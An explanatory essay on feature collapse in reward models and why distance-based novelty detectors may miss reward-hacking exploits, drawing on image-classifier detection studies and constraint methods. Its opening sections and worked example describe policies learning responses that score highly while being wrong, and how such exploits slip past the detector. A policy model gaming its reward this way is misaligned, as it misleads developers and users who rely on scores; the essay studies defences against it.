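# Feature collapse in reward models and the detection of novel policy outputs

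## How distance in a reward model's features is meant to reveal novel outputs

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to track how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The policy, a separate language model that writes the responses, then learns to produce text that scores well. This saves a great deal of human labour because a reward model can grade millions of responses without anyone reading them. But the reward model learned from a finite set of comparisons, so its scores can be trusted only on responses similar to those in the set, and optimization tends to move the policy toward responses that are different.

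One proposed safeguard measures how far each new response lies from the training data in the reward model's internal representation, and discounts the score when the distance is large. But the network acquired this representation by learning to predict preferences, and in the process it may have lost the property that distinguishes a bad response from a good one. In that case, the distance for the bad response stays small.

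### From comparisons to a score

A reward model usually starts life as a pretrained language model, a network that has already learned to predict the next word fragment across a very large body of text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the standard recipe: remove the final layer, which produces the next-word predictions, and put a single linear layer (the "head") in its place. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the rest of the network produces a vector of activations $e(x,y)$, the embedding, often read off at the last token of the text. The head takes a weighted sum of its entries:

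$$r(x,y) = w^\top e(x,y).$$

The embedding has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 8,192 in the 70-billion one. The score has one.

Nobody tells the network what the right score is. The training data consist of pairs in which a person preferred one response, $y_w$, to another, $y_l$, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links such choices to scores:

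$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95 percent chance. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, so the loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's.

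This loss depends only on differences in score, so adding 10 to every score does not change it. More generally, Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can determine only the directions of the weights that affect score differences. In an example they give of the comparison data, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One gave only Jacob Zuma's name. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, dated its information and advised checking a recent source, and the human rater preferred this answer. It was correct, but it was also longer and more careful in tone, and the label does not record which of these qualities led the rater to prefer it. If correct answers nearly always sound careful in the training data, a network can predict the raters' choices well from tone.

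The policy then learns to maximize the expected score, minus a penalty that slows its drift from the model it started as but doesn't stop it. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. This is called reward hacking or reward overoptimization, and a response that scores highly without being good is called an exploit. Selection is part of the cause. Any learned score equals the true quality plus some error, so a search for the highest score finds responses whose quality is greatly overestimated as well as responses that are good. The errors are also largest where the training data are sparse, which is where an optimized policy tends to end up.

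### Measuring distance in feature space

Hence the interest in novelty detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from outside the distribution a model was trained on. A detector needs some notion of "far", and ordinary straight-line distance is a poor one, because embeddings vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A displacement of 3 may be unremarkable along one direction and unheard of along another. The Mahalanobis distance, which dates from 1936, corrects for this. If the training embeddings have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a new embedding $z$ lies at distance

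$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

The formula is easier to understand in terms of the principal directions of the training data, the perpendicular axes along which the embeddings vary independently. Let $y_i$ be the displacement of $z$ from the mean along axis $i$, and $\lambda_i$ the variance of the training data along that axis. Then $D^2 = \sum_i y_i^2/\lambda_i$, so the squared distance is the sum of the squared displacements, each measured in standard deviations of the training data along its axis.

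Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a detector for image classifiers. They computed a trained classifier's mean embedding for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then used these to score a new image by its distance to the nearest class mean. In their main comparison, the classifier's training images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, and the novel images came from LSUN, a collection of scenes. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, their method detected 90.9 percent of the novel ones, compared with 45.6 percent for the best earlier method, which used the classifier's output probabilities.

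That figure is partly due to perturbing each image slightly before scoring it and combining distances from several layers. On an easier pair of datasets (CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, against photographs of house numbers), the last-layer distance alone caught 54.5 percent of the novel images, compared with 86.6 percent for the earlier method. With both additions, it caught 96.4 percent.

A reward model has no classes, so the natural version of the detector uses one mean for all training embeddings. Using a single mean instead of one per class seems to make little difference. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) ignored the class labels and fitted a single mean and covariance to the CIFAR-10 embeddings. The AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random novel input above a random familiar one, stayed at 0.939. Versions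 of the idea already exist for reward models. Zhang and colleagues compute an uncertainty from last-layer embeddings with a closely related formula, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies the Mahalanobis distance to a compressed embedding.

### Feature collapse

Distance-based detection assumes that novel inputs get novel embeddings. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) gave the name "feature collapse" to cases where this assumption fails and the network maps inputs from outside the training distribution to embeddings that familiar inputs already occupy. They observe that collapse can help accuracy. A classifier that maps every picture of a dog to nearly the same point discards breed, pose and background, none of which it needs to label the picture "dog".

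Their illustration has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, occasionally flipped by noise. Since $x_2$ never affects the label, the best possible classifier depends on $x_1$ alone. The input (1, 1000) is far from the training data because its second coordinate is a thousand standard deviations from the mean. But a network that has kept only $x_1$ represents this input as 1, a typical value, so any distance computed from that representation is small.

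Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that whether ignoring $x_2$ is a mistake depends on what $x_2$ is. If the features are medical measurements, a wildly abnormal value should be flagged. If $x_2$ is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training labels don't show which case applies. They propose a penalty during training that keeps the features responsive to changes in the input, but this can also make the network represent changes that are irrelevant.

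*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) requires the distance between any two inputs' features to be at least some fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs, and at most some larger multiple. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound keeps the features smooth. Mukhoti and colleagues note that the 2018 detector had no such condition on its feature space, and suggest that this may be why the detector needed its extra steps.

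For a reward model, $x_2$ could be something as ordinary as factual correctness in answers that raters could not check. The problem is also worse than in the two-feature example, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent. In preference data, the property that raters respond to is usually correlated with the property that developers care about, which is why people thought the ratings were worth collecting.

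### An example with numbers

Suppose that two features describe each response, how well supported it sounds ($a$) and how correct it is ($b$). Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data, and their correlation is 0.9. Suppose also that raters went by $a$ alone, so the preference predictor with the lowest loss depends only on $a$. Finally, suppose that the embedding keeps $a$ and drops $b$.

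With these numbers the squared Mahalanobis distance in the full two-feature space splits into two parts:

$$D^2 = a^2 + \frac{(b - 0.9a)^2}{0.19}.$$

The first part is the squared distance in the embedding. The second measures how far $b$ is from the value expected given $a$, relative to the variance that remains once $a$ is known (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). The embedding does not capture the second part.

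| Response | $(a, b)$ | Distance in the embedding | Distance in the full space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | (2, 2) | 2 | 2.05 |
| Exploit with ordinary polish | (2, −2) | 2 | 8.94 |
| Exploit with extreme polish | (6, 0) | 6 | 13.76 |

The embedding maps the good answer and the first exploit to the same point, so they get the same score and the same distance. In the full space, the exploit is far from the training data. Training responses that sound this well supported have an average correctness of 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so the exploit's correctness of −2 is nearly nine standard deviations below average. The exploit's two coordinates, 2 and −2, each occur in ordinary data, and only their combination is new.

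The detector still flags the response at (6, 0) in the embedding, because the response exceeds the training range on the feature that was kept. It can therefore catch exploits that push a kept feature to extremes, but it misses those that break the link between a kept feature and a dropped one, even if they would look obviously wrong to someone who could check the facts. In this one-dimensional embedding, the distance is the size of the score, up to a constant, so the detector catches nothing that a cap on suspiciously high scores would miss.

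The example is deliberately extreme. A real embedding has thousands of dimensions, and the pretrained network it comes from may represent correctness in some of them before any preference training. Zhang and colleagues' method relies on this possibility. They argue that pretraining gives the last layer a rich, general representation, and that mainly the head is tied to the preference data. But training usually updates the whole network along with the head, so the embedding can change too. Whether the objection from feature collapse holds depends on how much of the pretrained information survives, which is an empirical question.

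### The ceiling on any detector

Could a cleverer rule than the Mahalanobis distance recover what the embedding lacks? There is an exact limit, which uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions: the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Bates and Tecchio (2024), in *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024*, a set of lecture notes, prove that when one has to say which of two distributions a sample came from, the smallest achievable sum of the two error rates is 1 minus the total variation distance. Put the other way round, with $P$ for the distribution of embeddings of familiar responses and $Q$ for that of exploits:

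$$\text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

The bound holds for every detector whose only input is the embedding, including one trained on labelled exploits. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies the same inequality to software meant to detect machine-written essays and likewise concludes that better engineering cannot overcome it.

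Bates and Tecchio calculate that the total variation distance (TV) between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 is 0.04 when their means differ by 0.1, 0.38 when they differ by 1, and 0.87 when they differ by 3. Even when the means are a full standard deviation apart in the embedding, the two error rates add up to at least 0.62. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives an upper bound on AUROC of ½ + TV − TV²/2, so a total variation distance of 0.1 limits AUROC to at most 0.595.

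Computing an embedding cannot increase the total variation distance between two sets of responses. Any rule that tells the sets apart by their embeddings can also be applied to the responses, by computing the embeddings first. The best rule for responses is therefore at least as good as the best rule for embeddings. Each further layer of processing can likewise reduce the separation but not increase it.

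The example above shows how large the loss can be. Suppose familiar responses follow the training distribution, and the exploits are the same responses with the sign of $b$ reversed, so that (2, 2) becomes (2, −2). The two populations are identical in the embedding, so their total variation distance is 0 and no detector using the embedding can do better than chance. In the full space of both features, the distance is 0.71, and the simple rule of flagging any response whose $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs catches 86 percent of the exploits, with false alarms on 14 percent of the familiar responses.

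Pooling many responses can overcome a low ceiling on detection when the question is whether the policy as a whole has gone astray. Garland reports from earlier work that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/TV² independent samples, where TV is the total variation distance, so a distance of 0.04 might need several hundred responses or a few thousand. Pooling cannot help if the embedding distributions are identical, because the distance is then zero.

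### Gone, outweighed or faint

A distance detector can miss exploits because the network has discarded the relevant feature, or because the feature is present but irrelevant directions obscure it. A feature that the network preserves only weakly, with very little variance in the training data, need not cause a failure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) draws part of this distinction when it separates indistinguishable features from irrelevant ones.

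Novelty can be drowned out because the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over all directions, and each direction adds random variation whether or not it is related to the novelty. If the embedding keeps both features this time, the squared distance of the exploit at (2, −2) exceeds the good answer's by about 76. Adding 4,094 independent, normally distributed directions in which exploits and good answers do not differ makes the squared distance of any response fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 90. The exploit, which was obvious in two dimensions, then ranks above the good answer only about 72 percent of the time, even though both original features are unchanged.

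Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a real classifier. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-10, which contains similar photographs from different categories. Familiar and novel images differed along the 120 directions of largest variance but looked alike along the rest, which made up a large part of the total distance, and the AUROC was 0.750. Their fix, the relative Mahalanobis distance, takes the distance to each class and subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training data, so that directions common to every class cancel. This raised the AUROC to 0.811. In a simulation with one informative dimension among many uninformative ones, the AUROC rose from 0.831 to 1. The fix does not always help, however. For vision transformers on a harder benchmark,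 *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that it made a negligible improvement or worsened detection.

The same experiments also provide some evidence against the objection. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on the CIFAR-100 labels, the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.672 to 0.944. They suggest that tuning removed disruptive features that did not distinguish familiar inputs from novel ones. Whether training for a task hurts the detector therefore depends on which information the training discards.

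A faint feature can still reveal a novel output, because the Mahalanobis distance divides displacement in each direction by the usual spread in that direction. Suppose the embedding keeps $a$ at full size and shrinks $b$ to a hundredth of its size. The exploit's displacement and the usual spread both shrink by a factor of a hundred, so the distance is still 8.94. In straight-line distance, the good answer and the exploit would be almost indistinguishable. Kamoi and Kobayashi showed that this effect accounts for much of the Mahalanobis detector's performance in practice. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the nine directions of largest variance were enough for 94.1 percent accuracy, while the remaining 503 alone gave 20.5 percent. Yet those 503 were better at detecting house numbers as novel, with an AUROC of 0.941 compared with 0.881 for the top nine. The detector was using information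 in the embedding that the classifier hardly used. A preference-trained network could likewise retain traces of correctness that its score barely reflects.

With thousands of dimensions, estimates of very small variances are unreliable, and if the training embeddings do not span the whole space, the covariance matrix has no inverse. Engineers therefore often add a small constant to every variance before inverting. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that this caps the amplification, so novelty confined to directions of sufficiently low variance goes undetected. In the running example, adding 0.01 puts the good answer at distance 1.99 and the exploit at 2.03, which is too close to tell them apart.

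The two image studies seem to disagree about whether the high-variance or the low-variance directions hold the useful information, but they used different networks and different tests (other objects of a similar kind in one, house numbers in the other). *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compared many pretrained vision models and found both patterns. Some models came close to their best detection with a few high-variance directions, while one got its best result mainly from low-variance directions. The paper still counts the Mahalanobis distance among the strong baselines, but detection performance varied widely with the pretraining data and the tuning, and classification accuracy predicted it poorly.

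Given a collection of known exploits, one can test whether the feature is gone by training a classifier to distinguish their embeddings from those of an equal number of good answers. As Garland notes for essays, an accuracy of $\hat a$ on fresh examples implies a total variation distance of at least $2\hat a - 1$ between the two distributions, up to sampling error. If the classifier reaches 80 percent accuracy while the Mahalanobis detector is near chance, the embedding contains the information and the distance is the wrong way to extract it. If the classifier fails, that is weaker evidence that the feature is gone, since a better classifier might have succeeded.

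## Image classifiers that map new objects onto familiar ones

Image classifiers test the objection more cleanly than reward models do, because an experimenter can choose a category of object that is certain to be absent from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a small experiment in which ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, learned to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy. When the network then processed photographs of dogs, their embeddings overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

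Learning to tell cats from dogs would not have lowered the network's training loss, because fur or a pair of eyes is enough to tell a cat from a truck. A reward model could group an exploit with good answers in the same way if its training comparisons never required it to tell them apart. But a network needs to learn very little to separate three categories, and it presumably needs to learn more from preference data that cover thousands of different questions. The small experiment shows that collapse can happen in a network that performs its own task well, but not how common collapse is in networks with harder tasks.

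### Missing features and irrelevant ones

The same paper therefore examines four networks, two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, trained on ImageNet-1k, a far larger photograph collection with a thousand categories. The novel images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the thousand categories), Textures (close-up patterns) and iNaturalist (photographs of species). To split the Mahalanobis detector's error into parts, the paper compares the detector with two procedures that have an unfair advantage because they use the novel images.

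The first is a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of both familiar and novel images, and tested on images held out from each group. If even this classifier confuses the two groups, the embedding contains little information that any detector could use. The paper attributes the classifier's shortfall from a perfect AUROC to indistinguishable features and calls this error irreducible. The shortfall is only an estimate of that error, since the two groups can differ in ways that a linear boundary cannot separate. It was substantial on the harder novel sets.

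The second procedure still uses the Mahalanobis distance, but only along the most useful directions. The experimenters ran a principal component analysis on familiar and novel embeddings together, kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, and chose whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, which they attribute to removing irrelevant features. Choosing the best of four settings on the test data inflates the result a little, though probably by much less than 10 points.

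For the vision transformers, the restriction closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary detector and the linear classifier. So much of the failure in these networks came from the distance obscuring novelty that the embedding contained. This problem is less severe than the one with the dogs, and it might seem easy to fix by finding the useful directions once and discarding the rest.

But the useful directions depend on what the novel images are. In one of the vision transformers, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. A close-up of woven fabric differs from a photograph of a dog in almost every aspect of shape, whereas an unfamiliar beetle may differ from a familiar one only in fine detail, so a direction that is noise in one comparison can account for the whole difference in another.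 Similarly, a developer who tuned a reward model's detector on long-winded exploits would have no reason to expect the same directions to reveal flattering ones, and optimization can move the policy from the first kind to the second.

Training on examples of novelty has a similar limit. In another experiment from the paper, a network learned to sort images into keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as the training examples for the third category. It correctly put bottles and cans in that category because they resemble cups, but it did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Adding a classifier's output or a reward model's score to the distance does not separate inputs with indistinguishable features either, because the model computes that output or score from the same embedding.

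Detection improved slowly as networks grew. The paper compared twelve models of increasing size, the largest being ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale image data without category labels. Even with that model, the linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. The best detector scored lower still, and irrelevant features accounted for much of the gap between the two. A separate comparison of 54 models, which used the classifier's confidence as the detector, found a sudden improvement in networks that had first trained on ImageNet-21K. The ImageNet-OOD images come from that larger collection, so these networks had already learned about the supposedly novel categories. This result is encouraging for reward models to the extent that preference training preserves what the underlying language model had learned.

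### Novelty that a classifier can read and a distance cannot

A detector can also fail because the "novel" inputs were in the training data. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this while auditing a detector on a benchmark of scanned documents. The detector scored an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The benchmark had designated memos as the novel category, but the network had trained on memos, and the detector had used them to learn what familiar documents looked like. Deleting the memos and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911. The same change raised the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on embeddings from 0.555 to 0.937.

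The same error is easy to make with reward models. Human preference comparisons contain many bad responses, since every pair includes a rejected one, and a novelty detector fitted to all the responses will treat those kinds of bad response as familiar. If a test of the detector then uses similar responses as its exploits, a low AUROC doesn't show whether features have collapsed. Even a detector working as intended would let such responses through, so only the reward model's score could catch them.

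After this mistake was corrected, a classifier trained with labels still identified novel inputs more reliably than any unlabelled detector, and the title of Balachandran's paper refers to this result. The main version of the result uses 77 measurements of how a network's embedding moves when parts of the network are switched off, so it does not transfer directly to distances between embeddings. The gap was also modest in most of the corrected tests, between 0.02 and 0.10 AUROC.

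But two of the paper's tests on embeddings show a wide gap between a linear classifier trained with labels and the better of two distance methods, the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to nearby training examples. The first test used a ResNet-50 network trained on CIFAR-100 to detect images from CIFAR-10. The classifier scored 0.953 and the better distance method scored 0.635. The second test used RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to sort newsgroup posts by topic, to detect posts about Macintosh hardware, a topic left out of its training. The classifier scored 0.91 and the better distance method scored 0.57.

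The CIFAR-100 case was the only one of 24 pairs of image datasets in which the labelled classifier scored at least 0.95 and both distances scored below 0.65. With a vision transformer on the same two datasets, the labelled classifier scored 0.977 and the better distance scored 0.919. The two networks held roughly equal amounts of usable information about the novel images, but neither distance could detect much of it in the first network. None of the 18 pairs that Balachandran classed as far apart showed this failure. Exploits are more like the near pairs, because they answer the same prompts as good responses in much the same style.

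Balachandran explains the gap with a short argument about what a distance can use. Suppose that familiar and novel embeddings are both normally distributed with the same covariance, and that the novel ones are shifted by a fixed amount in some direction. Let $\delta$ be the length of the shift in standard deviations. A labelled classifier learns the direction and projects every embedding onto it. The Mahalanobis distance depends only on how far an embedding is from the mean, so it must add up the variation in all $d$ directions. Under these assumptions the two AUROCs are

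$$\text{known direction: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{distance alone: approximately } \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{4d+4\delta^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A shift of three standard deviations gives the labelled classifier an AUROC of 0.98 whatever the number of dimensions. For the distance it gives 0.67 in 100 dimensions and 0.53 in 4,096, the size of a typical reward model's embedding. The last figure is about the same as for the dogs, although here the network has discarded nothing.

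The near-chance AUROC for dogs is therefore weak evidence of collapse by itself. The plot in which dogs overlap with cats adds some support, but it shows only the two components with the greatest variance, and dogs and cats could differ in the others.

Dividing by the variance in each direction can make detection worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step as experimenters gradually replaced the covariance of a ResNet-50's ImageNet features with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into a straight-line one. Balachandran found the same tendency in most tests on the 77 measurements, where the signal was concentrated in high-variance directions and the Mahalanobis distance gave considerable weight to directions with almost no signal. In other cases, division makes a faint feature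 detectable, and there is no way to know which case applies without examples of the novelty.

### Forcing the network to keep inputs apart

If the problem is that training lets different inputs land on the same embedding, one could change the training so that they can't. Several groups tried this between 2020 and 2022. The condition they aimed for, as Mukhoti and colleagues write it, is

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; d_F\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1,x_2)$$

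for every pair of inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. Here $f$ is the part of the network that produces the embedding, $d_I$ is a distance between inputs, $d_F$ is a distance between embeddings, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound is what rules out collapse, and the upper one stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the embedding.

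Van Amersfoort and colleagues approached the condition through a penalty in their 2020 paper. Their network keeps a central point for each class and computes a value $K_c$ that is close to 1 when an input's embedding lies near the centre of class $c$ and falls towards 0 with distance. During training, they measure how quickly the sum of these values changes as the input changes, and penalize any departure from a rate of 1:

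$$\lambda\Big[\big\|\nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c\big\|_2^2 - 1\Big]^2.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A one-sided penalty, applied only to rates above 1, would make the function smooth but would not prevent collapse, because a network that gives every input the same output has a rate of zero and incurs no penalty. The experiments supported this reasoning. On a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, a network with the one-sided penalty remained confident in patches far from any training data, and the two-sided penalty removed these confident patches.

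It is not clear why the two-sided version works. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their argument for it "speculative", because the penalty has no effect on directions perpendicular to the gradient. In their earlier example with two features, only $x_1$ matters for the label. A function that changes at a rate of 1 with $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$ has a gradient of length exactly 1, so it incurs no penalty even though it has collapsed every difference in $x_2$. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the gradient at any image points in only one direction in that 3,072-dimensional space. By this reasoning, the network could have continued to ignore nearly everything it ignored before, and Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that more work is needed to explain why it apparently did not.

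In practice, the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the novel images were house numbers, while accuracy fell from 94.2 to 93.2 percent. But an ordinary classifier with the same architecture and no penalty reached 0.906 using only its output probabilities, so most of the improvement only closed the gap with the ordinary classifier. On an easier task, with clothing as the familiar images and handwritten digits as the novel ones, a light penalty raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, but a heavier one lowered it to 0.932.

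In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrated collapse in two dimensions, where it is easier to follow than in a high-dimensional network. They trained a network to separate two round clusters of points in a plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network squeezed the whole plane onto a line and mapped a marked point from an empty region onto one of the clusters. When they constrained the network, the points kept their relative positions.

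The constraint here was spectral normalization, in a network with residual connections. A residual layer computes $h(x) = x + g(x)$, so that it adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Spectral normalization limits how far a layer's weights can stretch the difference between two inputs, by dividing the weight matrix by its largest stretching factor. If $g$ never stretches a difference by more than a factor $c$, then

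$$\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\| \;\ge\; \|x_1-x_2\| - \|g(x_1)-g(x_2)\| \;\ge\; (1-c)\,\|x_1-x_2\|.$$

When $c$ is below 1, the correction is too small to cancel the original difference, so two distinct inputs cannot merge. This guarantees the lower bound that the gradient penalty only encourages, and it requires much less computation.

The guarantee is weak in a deep network, however, because the layers' factors multiply. If $c$ is 0.5, ten such layers could still bring two inputs about a thousand times closer together. Once $c$ reaches 1, there is no guarantee. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set their limit at 3, the lowest value that did not significantly reduce accuracy, which makes the right-hand side of the inequality negative. They also acknowledge that the steps in which the network reduces an image's resolution do not satisfy the condition. A fully reversible network would satisfy it, but they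 report that such networks need far more memory and can be hard to train. The practical version therefore had no proof behind it and has to be judged by its results.

### What the constraint achieved

In one comparison by van Amersfoort and colleagues, the same uncertainty method distinguished CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. But the unconstrained version used VGG-19, an older network without residual connections, while the constrained one used a Wide ResNet, which has them. A Wide ResNet without the constraint reached 0.932 using only its output probabilities. Because the architecture and the constraint changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

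Mukhoti and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained a residual network with spectral normalization, then fitted one normal distribution to the embeddings of each class. The method scored 0.979 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, compared with 0.944 for an ordinary classifier's output probabilities and 0.977 for the averaged predictions of five networks. The researchers accept that residual connections may explain part of this result, since these connections already make a network sensitive to changes in its input.

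The recipe worked much less well on harder images. With ImageNet as the familiar data and ImageNet-O, a difficult collection of objects from other categories, as the novel data, it scored 0.594 with one residual network and 0.632 with a wider one. These scores were better than those from output probabilities, which were at chance, and from averaging three networks, but they are still far from reliable. VGG-16, which has neither residual connections nor the constraint, scored 0.517.

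Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this family of methods differently. They corrupted images with noise, blur and similar damage, and checked whether a network's uncertainty was higher on the images it got wrong. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Mukhoti and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.673 for telling wrong predictions from right ones, compared with 0.782 for the ordinary classifier's output probabilities and 0.850 for an average over several networks. In simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, the AUROC for Mukhoti and colleagues' method fell to 0.467, which means its uncertainty tended to be slightly lower on its mistakes.

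Whether a prediction is wrong is a different question from whether an input is novel, and the methods remained competitive at detecting novelty. For a reward model, though, detecting error may be more important. A developer who subtracts a penalty for distance wants to penalize responses that the reward model has overrated, but some of the most distant responses will be good answers of an unusual kind. Postels and colleagues suggest that features contain information irrelevant to whether a prediction is correct, which makes distance in feature space a poor guide to error. Only one method in the family consistently did better than output probabilities, and it took its uncertainty from the predictions themselves.

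Postels and colleagues also checked whether a stronger constraint gave better uncertainty, as it should if preventing collapse were the reason for the improvement. They trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on rotated ones. For the 2020 gradient penalty, the correlation between the strength of the penalty and the quality of the uncertainty was −0.83, so stronger penalties went with worse uncertainty. Only one of the four methods they varied showed a clear positive correlation, at 0.76. That method makes the network keep enough information in its features to reconstruct the image, without directly tying distances between features to distances between inputs. They suspect that the usual choice of input distance explains the poor results, because straight-line distance between the pixels of two images has little to do with meaningful differences between them.

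### Reading an earlier layer

All these remedies require retraining. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) propose leaving the network unchanged and measuring novelty in an earlier layer, before collapse has happened. Later layers can only reduce the separation between two groups of inputs, so a difference that has vanished by the last layer may still exist in a middle layer.

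Jimenez and Katzfuss use two measurements to choose the layer. The first is the share of the total variance in a layer's features that lies within classes. When this share falls below 0.2, they treat the layer as collapsed, because images of the same class have nearly identical features there. The second is how accurately images can be classified by finding the nearest class average in that layer. They pick the most accurate layer that has not collapsed, compress its features, and fit a normal distribution to each class, much as Mukhoti and colleagues do at the last layer.

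The test used handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, as the familiar data and pictures of clothing as the novel data. Moving to an earlier layer raised VGG-16's AUROC from 0.93 to 1.0. ResNet-18 had little room to improve, because its last layer already gave 0.99 with or without spectral normalization. The VGG-16 result is encouraging for people who can't retrain their network, but clothes and digits are easy to tell apart, and the test included nothing like the dogs and cats.

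A reward model has no classes, so applying the method to one would require substitutes for both measurements. The obvious substitute for the second is how well a layer's features predict people's preferences. The first is harder to replace. One could measure how much a layer's features vary across responses with similar scores, but this wouldn't show which differences between responses the layer preserves. The variation could be large because the layer preserves differences in topic and length, even if it has lost differences in correctness. The class-based measurement has the same weakness, since a layer in which cats still differ by pose and background counts as uncollapsed whether or not it distinguishes cats from dogs.

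### What distance could play this role for text

The Lipschitz condition requires a distance between inputs, and text has no obvious one. The simplest candidate is the number of word changes needed to turn one text into another. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in "The drug is safe for children" reverses the meaning with one change, while the paraphrase "Children can take this medicine without risk" keeps the meaning but changes almost every word. The lower bound would therefore force the paraphrase far from the original, and the upper bound would keep the reversed sentence close to it. A reward model that satisfied the condition would be worse at telling the paraphrase from the reversal than a model with no constraint.

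Another option is to use the vectors a language model uses to represent individual words at its first layer. These are continuous, so one can compute a gradient and apply the 2020 penalty, and spectral normalization could use the distances between them. But a small step away from the vector for "safe" usually leads to a point that corresponds to no word. The gradient describes how the network responds to such steps, while a policy can only replace one word with another.

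Postels and colleagues mention one application of the constraint to language processing, in which a method that combines spectral normalization with a distance-sensitive output layer was tried on what they regard as toy problems. The language results in the more critical papers come from networks without the constraint. One is Balachandran's newsgroup test. The other, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, used BART, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar examples, about 95 percent of sentence pairs based on image captions also passed as familiar, so the detector did not separate them from familiar examples. But that test relied on the model's output probabilities and therefore shows little about distances between its embeddings.

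Reconstruction, which did best when Postels and colleagues varied its strength, looks easier to adapt to text than the distance-based methods because language models are already trained to predict text. Training a reward model to keep predicting text while it learns preferences would favor retaining more information than the preferences require. But the model could predict text using information about wording and still represent correctness badly.

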